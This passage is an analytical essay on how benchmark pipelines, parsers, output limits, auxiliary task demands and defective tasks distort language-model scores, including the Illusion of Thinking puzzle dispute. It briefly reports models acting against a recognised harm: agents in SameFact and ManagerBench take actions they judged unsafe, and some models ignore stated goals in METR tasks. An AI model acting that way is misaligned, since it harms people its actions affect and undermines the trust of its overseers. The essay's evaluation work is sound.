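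Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran a similar check on a much larger scale, with eight cybersecurity benchmarks, 48,662 questions and ten models. They distinguish re-scoring, which applies a new rule to stored outputs, from re-generation, which runs the model again under a new setting. Re-scoring isolates the effect of the rule because the outputs stay the same. On one benchmark, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3 per cent when its reply had to match the answer exactly and 80.0 per cent when the reply only had to begin with the answer.

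Re-generation showed that some benchmark settings had prevented models from answering. One benchmark ends generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and its reasoning contained a line break, so the benchmark received an empty reply. Removing this rule and leaving enough room for the reasoning raised the score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark allows five tokens per answer, but the service that hosts GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so every request failed. The grader then found enough matching answer letters in the error messages to give a score of 0.3 per cent. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4 per cent. Verma found the same effect on the mathematics problems, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.08 per cent with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18 per cent with 1,024. At 256 tokens it scored a plausible 51.55 per cent, although 59.2 per cent of replies had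 been cut off. Verma recommends reporting how many replies hit the limit.

Reading probabilities directly avoids the parser but can still give a misleadingly low score. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Verma got between 75.2 and 77.2 per cent from Qwen3-14B by three methods. A fourth method, which read the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the reply, gave 21.1 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give. This model's chat format doesn't reliably put the letter in that position. The corresponding gap was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model. Berriche and colleagues found that which method gives the higher score can also vary by model. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 45.7 per cent on generated answers and 86.6 per cent on probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9 and 59.2. Evaluators therefore can't assume that either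 method is safe for every model.

Lost answers can even raise a score. On a task that asks for the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, and both were right. The benchmark excludes unreadable answers, so it reported a score of 100 per cent, whereas counting them as wrong gives 0.2 per cent. Neither figure is a good measure of the model, which scored 70.9 per cent after Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, generation settings and scoring.

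These are the extreme cases. Among the eight models whose scores depended on the extraction rule, the median difference was 1.3 points, and the median difference between generated answers and probabilities was 2.8. Most scores in the audit would change little under a different rule, and evaluators shouldn't assume that every low score is a parsing error. But even moderate differences can reorder models. After standardisation, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. The standardised pipeline is also open to dispute because it relies on another language model to extract and judge the answers, although a second judge model agreed with 99.6 per cent of its verdicts.

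### Counting at each stage

A single score can't show where the answers went. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *MHGraphBench*, acknowledge this about their own test of mental-health knowledge, which requires a single letter as the answer. A low score there may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it doesn't reliably return one letter. To separate such causes, an evaluator can count how many answers the model emitted, how many the parser recognised, how many the harness executed and how many the grader credited. For the 100 multi-turn BFCL tasks, Wang and Sang's counts are:

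| Stage | Documented setup | Dedicated adapter |
|---|---|---|
| First reply contains a call | 69 | 97 |
| Parser extracts a call from the first reply | 0 | 97 |
| At least one call runs | 0 | 98 |
| Task succeeds | 0 | 19 |

In the first column, everything is lost between the first and second rows, so the evaluator should check the template and the parser. In the second column, the drop comes after execution, so the parser can't be the cause. The remaining possible causes are the model's choice of actions and defects in the tasks.

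Only the first count requires the model's raw output, which many logs discard, and without it the documented setup shows only zeros. Stored outputs also let an evaluator apply a corrected extractor later without running the model again, but they have to be complete. When Wang and Sang asked an annotator to check their text pattern, they supplied replies cut off at 2,400 characters. In one reply the call began at character 2,585, so the annotator marked it as containing no call.

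A zero in the first row is also ambiguous if the evaluator has kept only the replies. The chat template of DeepSeek-Coder, another programming model that Wang and Sang examined, never inserts the tool descriptions, so the model receives no information about its tools and emits no calls. The evaluator can discover this only by reading the full prompt that the model received.

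## What an interface demands beyond the capability tested

A model can also fail when nothing is lost between its output and its score, because every interface requires more than the capability it is meant to test. To report a faulty line, for example, a model may have to understand a question, count lines, follow a format and use a tool. Millière and Rathkopf call such a requirement an auxiliary demand if it lowers the model's performance and is conceptually independent of the capability being tested.

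A test's auxiliary demands, which are what it requires besides the capability being tested, differ from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds demands besides arithmetic. Hu and Frank (2024) use this example in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* to argue that removing auxiliary demands makes a test a better measure of the capability but doesn't necessarily make it easier.

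Researchers can disagree about whether a requirement is auxiliary. Language models solve many letter puzzles of the type "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", where the answer is MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original successes, replied that a scrambled alphabet forces a model to count letter positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf, who describe this dispute, add that people have to keep count too but can look back at the alphabet. Researchers could test the two explanations by printing a number beside each letter of the scrambled alphabet in the prompt, which should help a model much more if counting is the obstacle than if it can't reason by analogy.

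### Asking about a sentence or measuring its probability

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, studied the added demand of having a model put its judgment of a sentence into words. At the time, some linguists were asking GPT-3 and ChatGPT which sentences were grammatical and citing the wrong answers as evidence against the models' knowledge of language. Hu and Levy objected that such a question tests both whether the model's predictions follow the grammar and whether the model can report this when asked.

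One of their items is the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The direct method runs each sentence through the model, without asking it a question, and multiplies the probabilities it assigns to the successive words. Suppose that after "Every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.02 and "have" a probability of 0.0005, and that "studied" is equally likely after either (these probabilities are invented). The correct sentence is then 40 times as probable as the other, so the model passes.

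The prompted method numbers the two sentences, asks which is better English, and compares the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". To pass, the model has to understand the question, compare the sentences and connect the better one with its number. Hu and Levy ask twice, with the order reversed, to offset any preference for one number. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 when the correct sentence comes first and 0.7 when it comes second. The grammar clearly affects the answer, but "1" wins both times, so the model is right once and wrong once. If this happens on every item, the prompted score is 50 per cent, the same as chance, even if the model passes every item by the direct method.

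Hu and Levy tested six models: three from Google's Flan-T5 family, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose the more plausible of two last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judged single sentences, and compared pairs of sentences. The direct method nearly always gave the best result. The two methods agreed less as the task and the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy read the answers to their questions as probabilities too, so errors in parsing the answers can't have caused the gap.

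These models are now old, and Hu and Levy tried only three wordings per task, without worked examples. Such examples can improve performance a great deal. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which people had outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

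Measuring probabilities isn't always less demanding than prompting, either. When Hu and Levy repeated the sentence comparison in Mandarin with one GPT-3.5 model, the direct method was right on about 60 per cent of pairs and the prompts on about 80 per cent. They suggest that a model built mainly for English may score an isolated Chinese sentence badly and benefit from the extra Chinese text in the prompt. If so, the direct method added its own demand by requiring the model to work without context.

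### Smaller models lose more

Hu and Frank asked whether auxiliary demands lower every model's performance equally. A small model that lacks a capability should do badly on any test of it. But if the demands are hiding the capability, a less demanding test should help small models more than large ones. They tested 13 base models (not yet trained to answer questions) from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks.

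| Task | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Evidence that the gap shrinks with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | Write the digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | p = 0.009 |
| Solve a trick question | Write the answer | Compare the correct answer with the tempting one | Not significant |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Measure the probability of the word | p = 0.005 |
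| Recognise the grammatical sentence | Answer "1" or "2" | Compare the sentences' probabilities | p = 0.046 |

The p-values give the chance of a pattern at least this strong if model size made no difference to the gap. They don't measure how large the gap is, and the result for grammar is close to the conventional limit of 0.05. The Pythia family was an exception on several tasks, where its gap hardly changed with model size. Hu and Frank suspect this is because its developers trained it on at most about a tenth as much text as the others.

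The trick questions show that a less demanding test can also give too much credit. In one question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. Larger models strongly favored the tempting answers. Small models slightly favored the correct answers over the tempting ones, but they favored unusual answers over both. A test that compares only the correct and tempting answers therefore counts a small model as successful on a question it would almost never answer correctly, and I would not call that a hidden ability to avoid the tempting answer.

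Choosing from a list can also demand more than writing an answer. Hu and Frank mention a study by Peter West and colleagues in which models wrote better answers than they chose, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately tempting. An evaluator therefore has to look at the test items to judge which interface demands less.

Because an interface's extra demands hinder small models more than large ones, a panel that works for a large model may not work for a small one. Suppose all five interfaces require the model to interpret a question, and a large model succeeds on all of them. This shows that the interfaces can register the capability in the large model. A smaller model that has the capability may still fail all five because it can't handle the questions, and the large model's success wouldn't reveal this shared fault.

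### Why an ability can seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models seem to lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. Auxiliary demands can create this appearance even when every skill involved improves gradually. Suppose a test requires the capability plus ten small demands, such as placing each part of the answer in the right field, and an answer counts only if the model gets all eleven right. If these successes are independent and each demand has the same success rate, the score is the capability's success rate multiplied by that shared rate to the tenth power. The figures below are invented.

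| Model | Success on the capability alone | Success on each demand | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 80% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Small | 85% | 80% | 9% |
| Large | 90% | 95% | 54% |
| Largest | 95% | 99% | 86% |

The capability rises by only five points at each step, but the score rises by 45 points between the small and the large model. An evaluator who sees only the last column might conclude that the capability first appears somewhere between those two sizes. A test without the ten demands would have shown that the smallest model already had most of the capability.

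Hu and Frank saw a related pattern in ten versions of the open model OLMo 7B saved during its training, which they tested on digit patterns and word prediction. The model succeeded earlier in training on the less demanding tests. On word prediction, the probability measured directly rose quickly and then levelled off, while the probability measured by asking the model a question kept climbing. They conclude that the model size at which an ability becomes visible depends partly on how well the model handles the demands of the test.

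This doesn't prove that any particular case of emergence was an illusion. To show that, a researcher would have to remove the interface's extra demands and find that the ability had been rising smoothly. For someone who can use the model only through that interface, the sudden improvement is real.

### The same safety fact in a judgment and in an action

Newer models answer questions easily, but they increasingly work as agents, and choosing an action can also demand more than the capability being tested. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 pairs of situations in which a model is about to take a proposed action, such as sending a data file to an outside recipient. The two situations in a pair differ in one fact that makes the action safe or unsafe. For example, the file contains only regional totals in one version and individual medical details in the other.

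Six models were tested on each pair through three interfaces. In the judgment interface, the model says whether to allow or block the action. In the checkpoint interface, it acts as an agent but may only take the proposed action or stop. In the open interface, it may also choose another action. The table gives the effect of the changed fact in percentage points. For judgment, this is how much more often the model blocks the unsafe version than the safe one. For the other two interfaces, it is how much less often the model takes the proposed action in the unsafe version than in the safe one.

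| Model | Judgment | Checkpoint | Open action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

GLM is the extreme case. As a judge, it blocked 59.4 per cent of the unsafe actions and only 0.6 per cent of the safe ones. As an agent with an open choice, it took the proposed action in 98.3 per cent of the unsafe cases and in every safe one. An evaluator who used only the open interface would find almost no sign that GLM can distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones.

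The loss also depends on the type of fact. When an explicit rule forbade the action, the effect on Mistral fell only from 86.7 points in judgment to 78.7 in open action, but the effect on DeepSeek fell from 88.3 to 5.8. An evaluator therefore can't get the action score by subtracting a standard amount from the judgment score.

Part of the gap may come from the wording. In the judgment prompts, the model is asked whether the action is unsafe or breaks a safety constraint, while in the agent prompts it is asked for the correct next action, with no mention of safety. A model might be able to recognize an unsafe action but not check for one without a reminder. However, the checkpoint prompt doesn't mention safety either, and the fact still had an effect of 36.1 points on GLM there, so the missing reminder can't be the whole explanation.

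Chen and colleagues ran a further experiment on what distinguishes the checkpoint from the open interface. Announcing a checkpoint, and telling the model that no tool would run and no further turn would follow, increased the effect in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. The experiment can't show which of these announcements mattered because they were made together. Removing the alternative actions had inconsistent results, on average increasing the effect by 20.4 points for DeepSeek and reducing it by 6.3 for Gemma. The models chose an alternative in only 111 of 43,200 responses across the whole experiment, so the mere presence of the options changed what they did.

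The results may not predict what GLM would do in real use, because the agent prompts told the models they were in an inert mock sandbox, where an unsafe action harms nobody, and Chen and colleagues recorded only the first response. Some pairs may also be ambiguous, since two human annotators both approved only 105 of 120 sampled pairs on all five criteria.

### The same action in two notations

An interface can also demand skill with a notation. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compares two common ones. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a model calls a named tool with labelled arguments in JSON. On a command line, it types a command such as `go --destination 'desk 1'`. In the study, both notations offered the same actions, and the same code carried them out. Shi and colleagues gave six models 334 tasks each in the text environments ALFWorld (a simulated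 household), WebShop (an online shop) and ScienceWorld (a set of science experiments).

Neither notation was better overall. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 per cent with the command line and 20.1 with MCP in ALFWorld, but 59.5 with the command line and 64.4 with MCP in WebShop. Hu and Frank's rule about size doesn't fit these results well. In ALFWorld, the gaps between the notations for the four Qwen3 models, ordered from 4 to 32 billion parameters, were 3.0, 9.7, 36.6 and 4.5 points, so the smallest model had the smallest gap. Their rule concerned tests where one plainly demands less than the other, and it isn't clear which notation demands less here.

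In one shopping task, the command line's quoting rules blocked a sensible search. The model had to find a men's dress shirt and typed the search phrase between single quotation marks. The apostrophe in "men's" ended the quotation early, so the program rejected the command. The model then searched successfully with "mens", but it later ran out of steps without buying a suitable shirt. The same model completed the task with MCP, where an apostrophe causes no trouble. The rejected command really was malformed, unlike the usable calls that the Hermes parser ignored. One example can't show that the apostrophe caused the eventual failure, because the two runs differed in many later steps.

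To find out which part of an interface matters, Shi and colleagues stopped the tasks at 338 fixed decision points. At each one, they chose between the two notations separately for the prompt's description of the actions, the model's response, and the program's report of results, and sampled eight responses for each of the eight combinations. For Qwen3-32B in ALFWorld, changing only the response format from MCP to the command line raised the share of responses that the program couldn't read as an action from 1 to 87 per cent. When the prompt described the actions in command-line style, the same change raised it from 0 to 89 per cent.

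In complete runs, though, only 5.7 per cent of this model's command-line attempts failed for any reason, and its score was just 4.5 points lower than with MCP. The two tests differ in several ways, including that Shi and colleagues sampled with randomness only at the fixed points. The swap therefore identifies a component that can block the model, but it poorly estimates how much that component hinders the model in ordinary use.

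The notation also affected which actions the models chose. Of 2,004 pairs of runs, 94.3 per cent diverged, usually because the model had picked a different action and less often because it had failed to express one. Correcting a command's format doesn't change which action the model chose, so after a failure Shi and colleagues had the model first choose an action in a neutral format, then express that fixed choice in the required notation. Gemini-2.5-Flash improved in all three environments with both notations, by 0.8 to 9.0 points. This procedure allows up to three requests after a failure, while the ordinary one allows a single retry, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

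### Elephants and mirrors

Animal researchers met a physical version of this problem in the mirror test. An animal passes if it uses a mirror to examine a mark on its body that it can't see directly. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants had failed, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss tested three other Asian elephants with a much larger mirror that the animals could approach and touch. One of them repeatedly touched the mark on her head.

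With a small mirror, an elephant has to recognise itself from a partial view, which has little to do with whether it can recognise itself at all. The later study therefore weakens the conclusion that elephants lack the capacity. It doesn't prove that the small mirror caused the earlier failure, because the animals and their surroundings also differed, and two of the three elephants failed even with the large mirror. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the test also requires an animal to be interested in removing the mark. An animal may recognise itself and lack that interest, and changing the mirror wouldn't reveal this.

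### When a demand belongs to the capability

One may object that some of these demands are not auxiliary. An agent that calls a transfer unsafe and then makes it is dangerous, regardless of what it knows. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, ManagerBench, in which models recognised that an option was harmful and still chose it when it served their assigned goal. It would be wrong to call such a model safe on the ground that acting is an extra demand.

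This objection is correct, but it concerns a different claim. If the claim is that GLM can recognise an unsafe transfer, choosing an action is auxiliary, and the 1.7 points from the open interface badly understate the model's ability. But choosing an action is the capability being tested if the claim is that GLM refrains from unsafe transfers, and the 58.8 points from the judgment interface then badly overstate it. An evaluator worried about safety in use should make the second claim and state that it concerns action rather than knowledge. Similarly, handling quotation marks matters little to whether a model can shop but a great deal to whether it can operate a command line.

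Hu and Levy discuss a stricter position held by the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, since extra time and resources don't help it correct a mistake as they would help a person. They answer that the model's competence may lie in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and that a prompt may fail to reveal it. I find their answer more convincing for grammar, where measuring the probabilities directly captures something that prompting misses. It is less convincing for actions, because an agent's probabilities don't help if it still makes the transfer.

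An evaluator can abuse the reply to the objection by deciding after the test what the claim was, then excusing any failure by calling the troublesome requirement auxiliary. The evaluator should therefore write down the claim and the demands of each interface before running the model. Testing a demand separately also helps. In the grammar example, the evaluator could keep the numbered sentences and the answers "1" and "2", but ask which sentence contains the word "dog". A model that stays at chance on this question can't use the format, so its failure on the grammar question is almost no evidence about its grammar. If it answers correctly, the format alone isn't the obstacle, although the format and the grammar together might still be too much for it.

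## Tasks that cannot be passed, and the dispute over puzzle scores

An evaluator can remove every unnecessary demand from an interface and still record a zero if nobody could pass the task. Suppose the fault in a program is in line 41, but the answer key gives line 14. A model that finds the fault will fail in multiple choice, free text, log-probabilities and the internal probe, because all four use the same key. The tool-call interface runs the program's tests instead, so it could still register the success. But if a missing software library makes those tests fail too, no new prompt or parser will help.

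A single defective task only lowers a score. If a quarter of the tasks cannot be passed, a perfect model scores 75 per cent. A defect can produce a zero across the whole panel only if it affects every task, as the missing library does. This is more likely when an evaluation consists of a few long tasks that share one environment.

### When a zero points to the task

According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), when a frontier model (one of the most capable available) never passes a task in many trials, such as 100, this is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". Anthropic advises evaluators to recheck the instructions and the grader in such cases. It bases this rule of thumb on its experience building evaluations and gives no count to support it.

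Whether the rule holds depends on how many tasks are broken and how many are sound but too hard. In an invented set of 100 tasks, five are broken. If only two of the sound tasks are too hard for the model, it will score zero on seven tasks, five of which (71 per cent) are broken. But if the designers chose hard problems and 40 sound tasks are too hard for the model, only five of the 45 zeros (11 per cent) come from broken tasks. The rule therefore suits tests of everyday agent work, which is what Anthropic is writing about, better than benchmarks designed to exceed what current models can do. The rule also depends on running many trials, because a model that passes a sound task only occasionally can easily fail every time in a handful of attempts.

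One of Anthropic's examples is CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research from its code. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the answer key had 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved random processes whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less constrained harness, the model's score rose to 95 per cent.

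Anthropic reports only the combined effect of these changes, so nobody can divide the 53-point gain among them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss from overly strict numerical grading at 17 per cent for this model, but that figure depends on the rest of the setup. A grader that rejects rounded numbers lowers the score only slightly while the harness prevents the model from producing any numbers, but lowers it much more once the model finishes most of its tasks.

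A defect can also penalise some models and spare others. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, had several tasks that told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. If the stated score were 90, an agent that stopped at exactly 90 would fail. Anthropic reports that this penalised models like Claude, which followed the instruction, while models that ignored the stated goal got better scores. An evaluator who checked such a task by running a different model might see a pass and conclude that the task was sound. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of METR's tasks, led to a 16 per cent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

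Other tasks leave out something the grader requires. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source, found that a task might require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. An agent could then write a correct script and fail.

It isn't always clear that the grader is wrong. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to help the customer. The benchmark counted this as a failure. Anthropic considers it a better solution for the user than the expected one, though an airline might disagree. The answer key is too narrow if the score is meant to show that the model can solve customers' problems, but the failure may be deserved if the score is meant to show that it applies a policy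 as its employer intended.

### Audits of the tasks that models fail

SWE-bench Verified is a well-known benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. A model solves a problem by changing the code so that the failing tests pass without breaking any others. In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

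This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since these problems were chosen because models often failed them. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16 per cent of the benchmark would have tests that reject correct work. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. A model that has memorized the developers' original fix may pass a test that requires a detail missing from the instructions, so one model's success doesn't prove that the instructions are sufficient.

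Kirgis and colleagues found an even higher proportion of defects in the airline part of τ-bench. They had logs of 13 models attempting its 50 tasks, and began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and that the more capable agents failed relatively more often. Two language models then read failed runs together with the airline's policy and the answer key. They had to judge whether the agent had obeyed the policy and reasonably done what the customer asked, and whether a defect in the benchmark best explained the failure. Finally, the researchers checked every task themselves. They judged 25 of the 50 defective:

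| Defect | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | The key expects a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The simulated customer doesn't specify which booking to cancel |
| Error in the database, tools or grading | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

The defects in the first row may explain why better agents sometimes did worse, since an agent that follows the policy faithfully will always fail a task with such a defect.

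The benchmark's usual score is the share of tasks that an agent would pass on all five attempts. Removing the defective tasks raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent, and Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability. However, the average number of tasks passed hardly changed, going from 10.4 of 50 to 10 of 25. The agents had reliably passed almost none of the defective tasks, so removing them mainly halved the denominator. The higher figure is a better estimate of the agents' reliability on sound tasks, but it doesn't show that they would pass 40 per cent of the defective tasks after a repair, because Kirgis and colleagues didn't repair and rerun them.

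The audit was also designed to find only errors that counted against the agents, because the judge models were instructed to set aside every successful run. An auditor who looks for flaws in a task only after an agent fails it will raise the score, even if the reasons for excusing the failure are weak. Auditing passed tasks by the same criteria would guard against this, as would hiding the results from whoever decides whether a task is sound.

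Careful auditors can disagree about the same task. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 of the 50 tasks as defective, and 20 of these were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. The count of defective tasks is 20 if both teams must agree and 29 if one team's flag is enough. The judge models flagged more tasks than either team, with 35 for GPT-5, including 12 that the researchers considered sound, and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, including 9. These models can help choose which tasks a person should read first, but an evaluator who relied on them alone would excuse too many of the agents' failures.

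For multiple-choice tests, the pattern of wrong answers can point to a wrong key. If the key is wrong, models that find the right answer will agree with each other and disagree with the key, whereas models that guess should spread their errors over the wrong options. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, applied this idea to MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions about images. They ran three models and found 134 questions (8.9 per cent) on which all readable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. The rate was highest for questions about what an image shows and lowest for mathematics and logical reasoning.

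Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a wrong key than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of the three models were both marked wrong, they chose the same option in 64 to 74 per cent of cases. Shuffling the answers across questions, which removes any effect of the individual question, reduced this to 26 or 27 per cent. Some of the overlap could come from wrong keys, but a misleading picture could also lead all three models to the same wrong answer. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore call the 134 questions candidates for human review. An early version of their software mistakenly recorded the key's answer as the model's, which hid most of the disagreements and reduced the count from 134 to 12.

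Checking the task before drawing conclusions about the model avoids some of these mistakes. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend this order in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* because faults in the environment can distort any measurement of capability. Reading every log is rarely practical, so they suggest starting with runs that contain tool errors or end close to a limit, and with models that solved harder tasks but failed easier ones. That last pattern is especially useful for finding broken tasks, but it requires a measure of difficulty independent of the models' own scores.

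### What a reference solution can prove

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, meaning a known correct answer that passes every grader. If it passes, the task is solvable and the grader accepts at least one correct answer. This excludes some defects but not others:

| Defect | Will a reference solution reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The environment lacks a software library | Yes, if the solution runs in the same environment as the model |
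| The task has no solution | Yes, because nobody can write one |
| Results vary randomly between runs | Sometimes, so the evaluator should run it repeatedly |
| The instructions omit a file path | Not if its author knows the path from the tests |
| The grader requires more than the stated score | Only if the solution stops exactly at that score |
| The answer key is wrong | Not if its author copied the answer from the key |
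| The tests reject other correct solutions | No |
| The answer is too long for the model's output limit | No, because the solution doesn't pass through the model |

In most cases where the check fails, whoever wrote the solution has information that the model lacks. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the reference solution to each problem is the fix that the developers made, and it passes the tests. Yet OpenAI found tests that reject other correct fixes.

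A second expert who sees only the model's instructions can find several of the defects that a reference solution doesn't reveal. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer and could pass the task themselves. If the second expert fails because they saved the script in a different folder, the evaluator can see that the instructions left out the path. The evaluator can also test whether a grader is too narrow by giving it several correct solutions that differ from the reference. The evaluator also needs to try deliberately wrong solutions, because a grader that accepts everything would pass all the other checks.

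### The collapse on two puzzles

A dispute began in June 2025 over a set of scores affected by an impossible task, possibly by an output limit, and by a real weakness in the models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable size. Newspapers reported the results widely.

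Most of the argument was about two of the four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

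The prompt explained the rules and asked for the complete list of moves. A program then carried out the moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer a failure. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per model and puzzle size, and allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They kept only answers in the requested format, so a parser fault is unlikely to explain the failures.

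Every reasoning model tested scored near zero once a puzzle exceeded a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks but collapsed at about eight. It failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. As puzzles neared the size at which a model collapsed, it began to write less reasoning, although most of its token budget remained. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models are fundamentally limited in carrying out exact steps.

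Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a comment titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen alleged that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits and that many of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. These two objections need separate checks, since one could be right and the other wrong.

### Did the models run out of space?

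Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. At that rate, a list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the output budget of 64,000, but a list for 13 disks takes about 82,000 and exceeds it. The prompt also told models to include the complete list whenever they considered a solution in their working. A model that followed this instruction and then repeated the list in its answer would run out of space at 12 disks. Lawsen is therefore right that the largest puzzles tested the output budget, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

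But the collapse starts much earlier. Eight disks require 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. An early version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models rewrite the whole list after each move, which would have used up the budget at about seven disks and explained the collapse. Other commenters pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and proposes that models stop early because they wrongly expect to run out of space. The evidence is a reply someone else posted online, in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

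In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models made mistakes long before they needed to stop. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. A model that deliberately abbreviates its answer should write correct moves and then stop, so a wrong move at position 40 is an error regardless of the length the model expected. A model that expects a long answer could still work less carefully from the start, and the shrinking amount of working fits that idea.

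Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the previous one ended, so no single answer had to be long. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. At larger sizes, the copies often moved disks back and forth legally without ever finishing, while still using many tokens.

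Short answers therefore didn't remove the failure, which counts strongly against the output limit as its cause at eight disks. The experiment doesn't exclude an accumulation of small errors. One wrong move in any request still ruined the whole trial, and the complete solution still took 255 moves. (Splitting the puzzle among many calls and checking each one can take a system much further, but then the harness does part of the work.)

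### Can small errors explain the collapse?

Lawsen's comment includes a formula for such an accumulation. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any error is fatal, the probability of a perfect answer of $T$ tokens is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^T$$

For 10,000 tokens, Lawsen calculates a success rate below 37 per cent if the per-token accuracy $p$ is 0.9999, and below 0.005 per cent if $p$ is 0.999. Both figures are correct, but 10,000 tokens corresponds to ten disks, and the models collapsed on puzzles with fewer disks. The table applies the formula to other puzzle sizes, assuming 10 tokens per move.

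| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Success if p = 0.9999 | Success if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.004% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | practically 0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which requires a per-token accuracy $p$ close to 0.9999, and near zero with eight, which requires about 0.999 or less. No single value of $p$ produces both results, so $p$ must have fallen as the puzzle grew. Lawsen doesn't claim that the formula fully describes the models, and criticises it for assuming that they can't notice and adapt to their own limitations.

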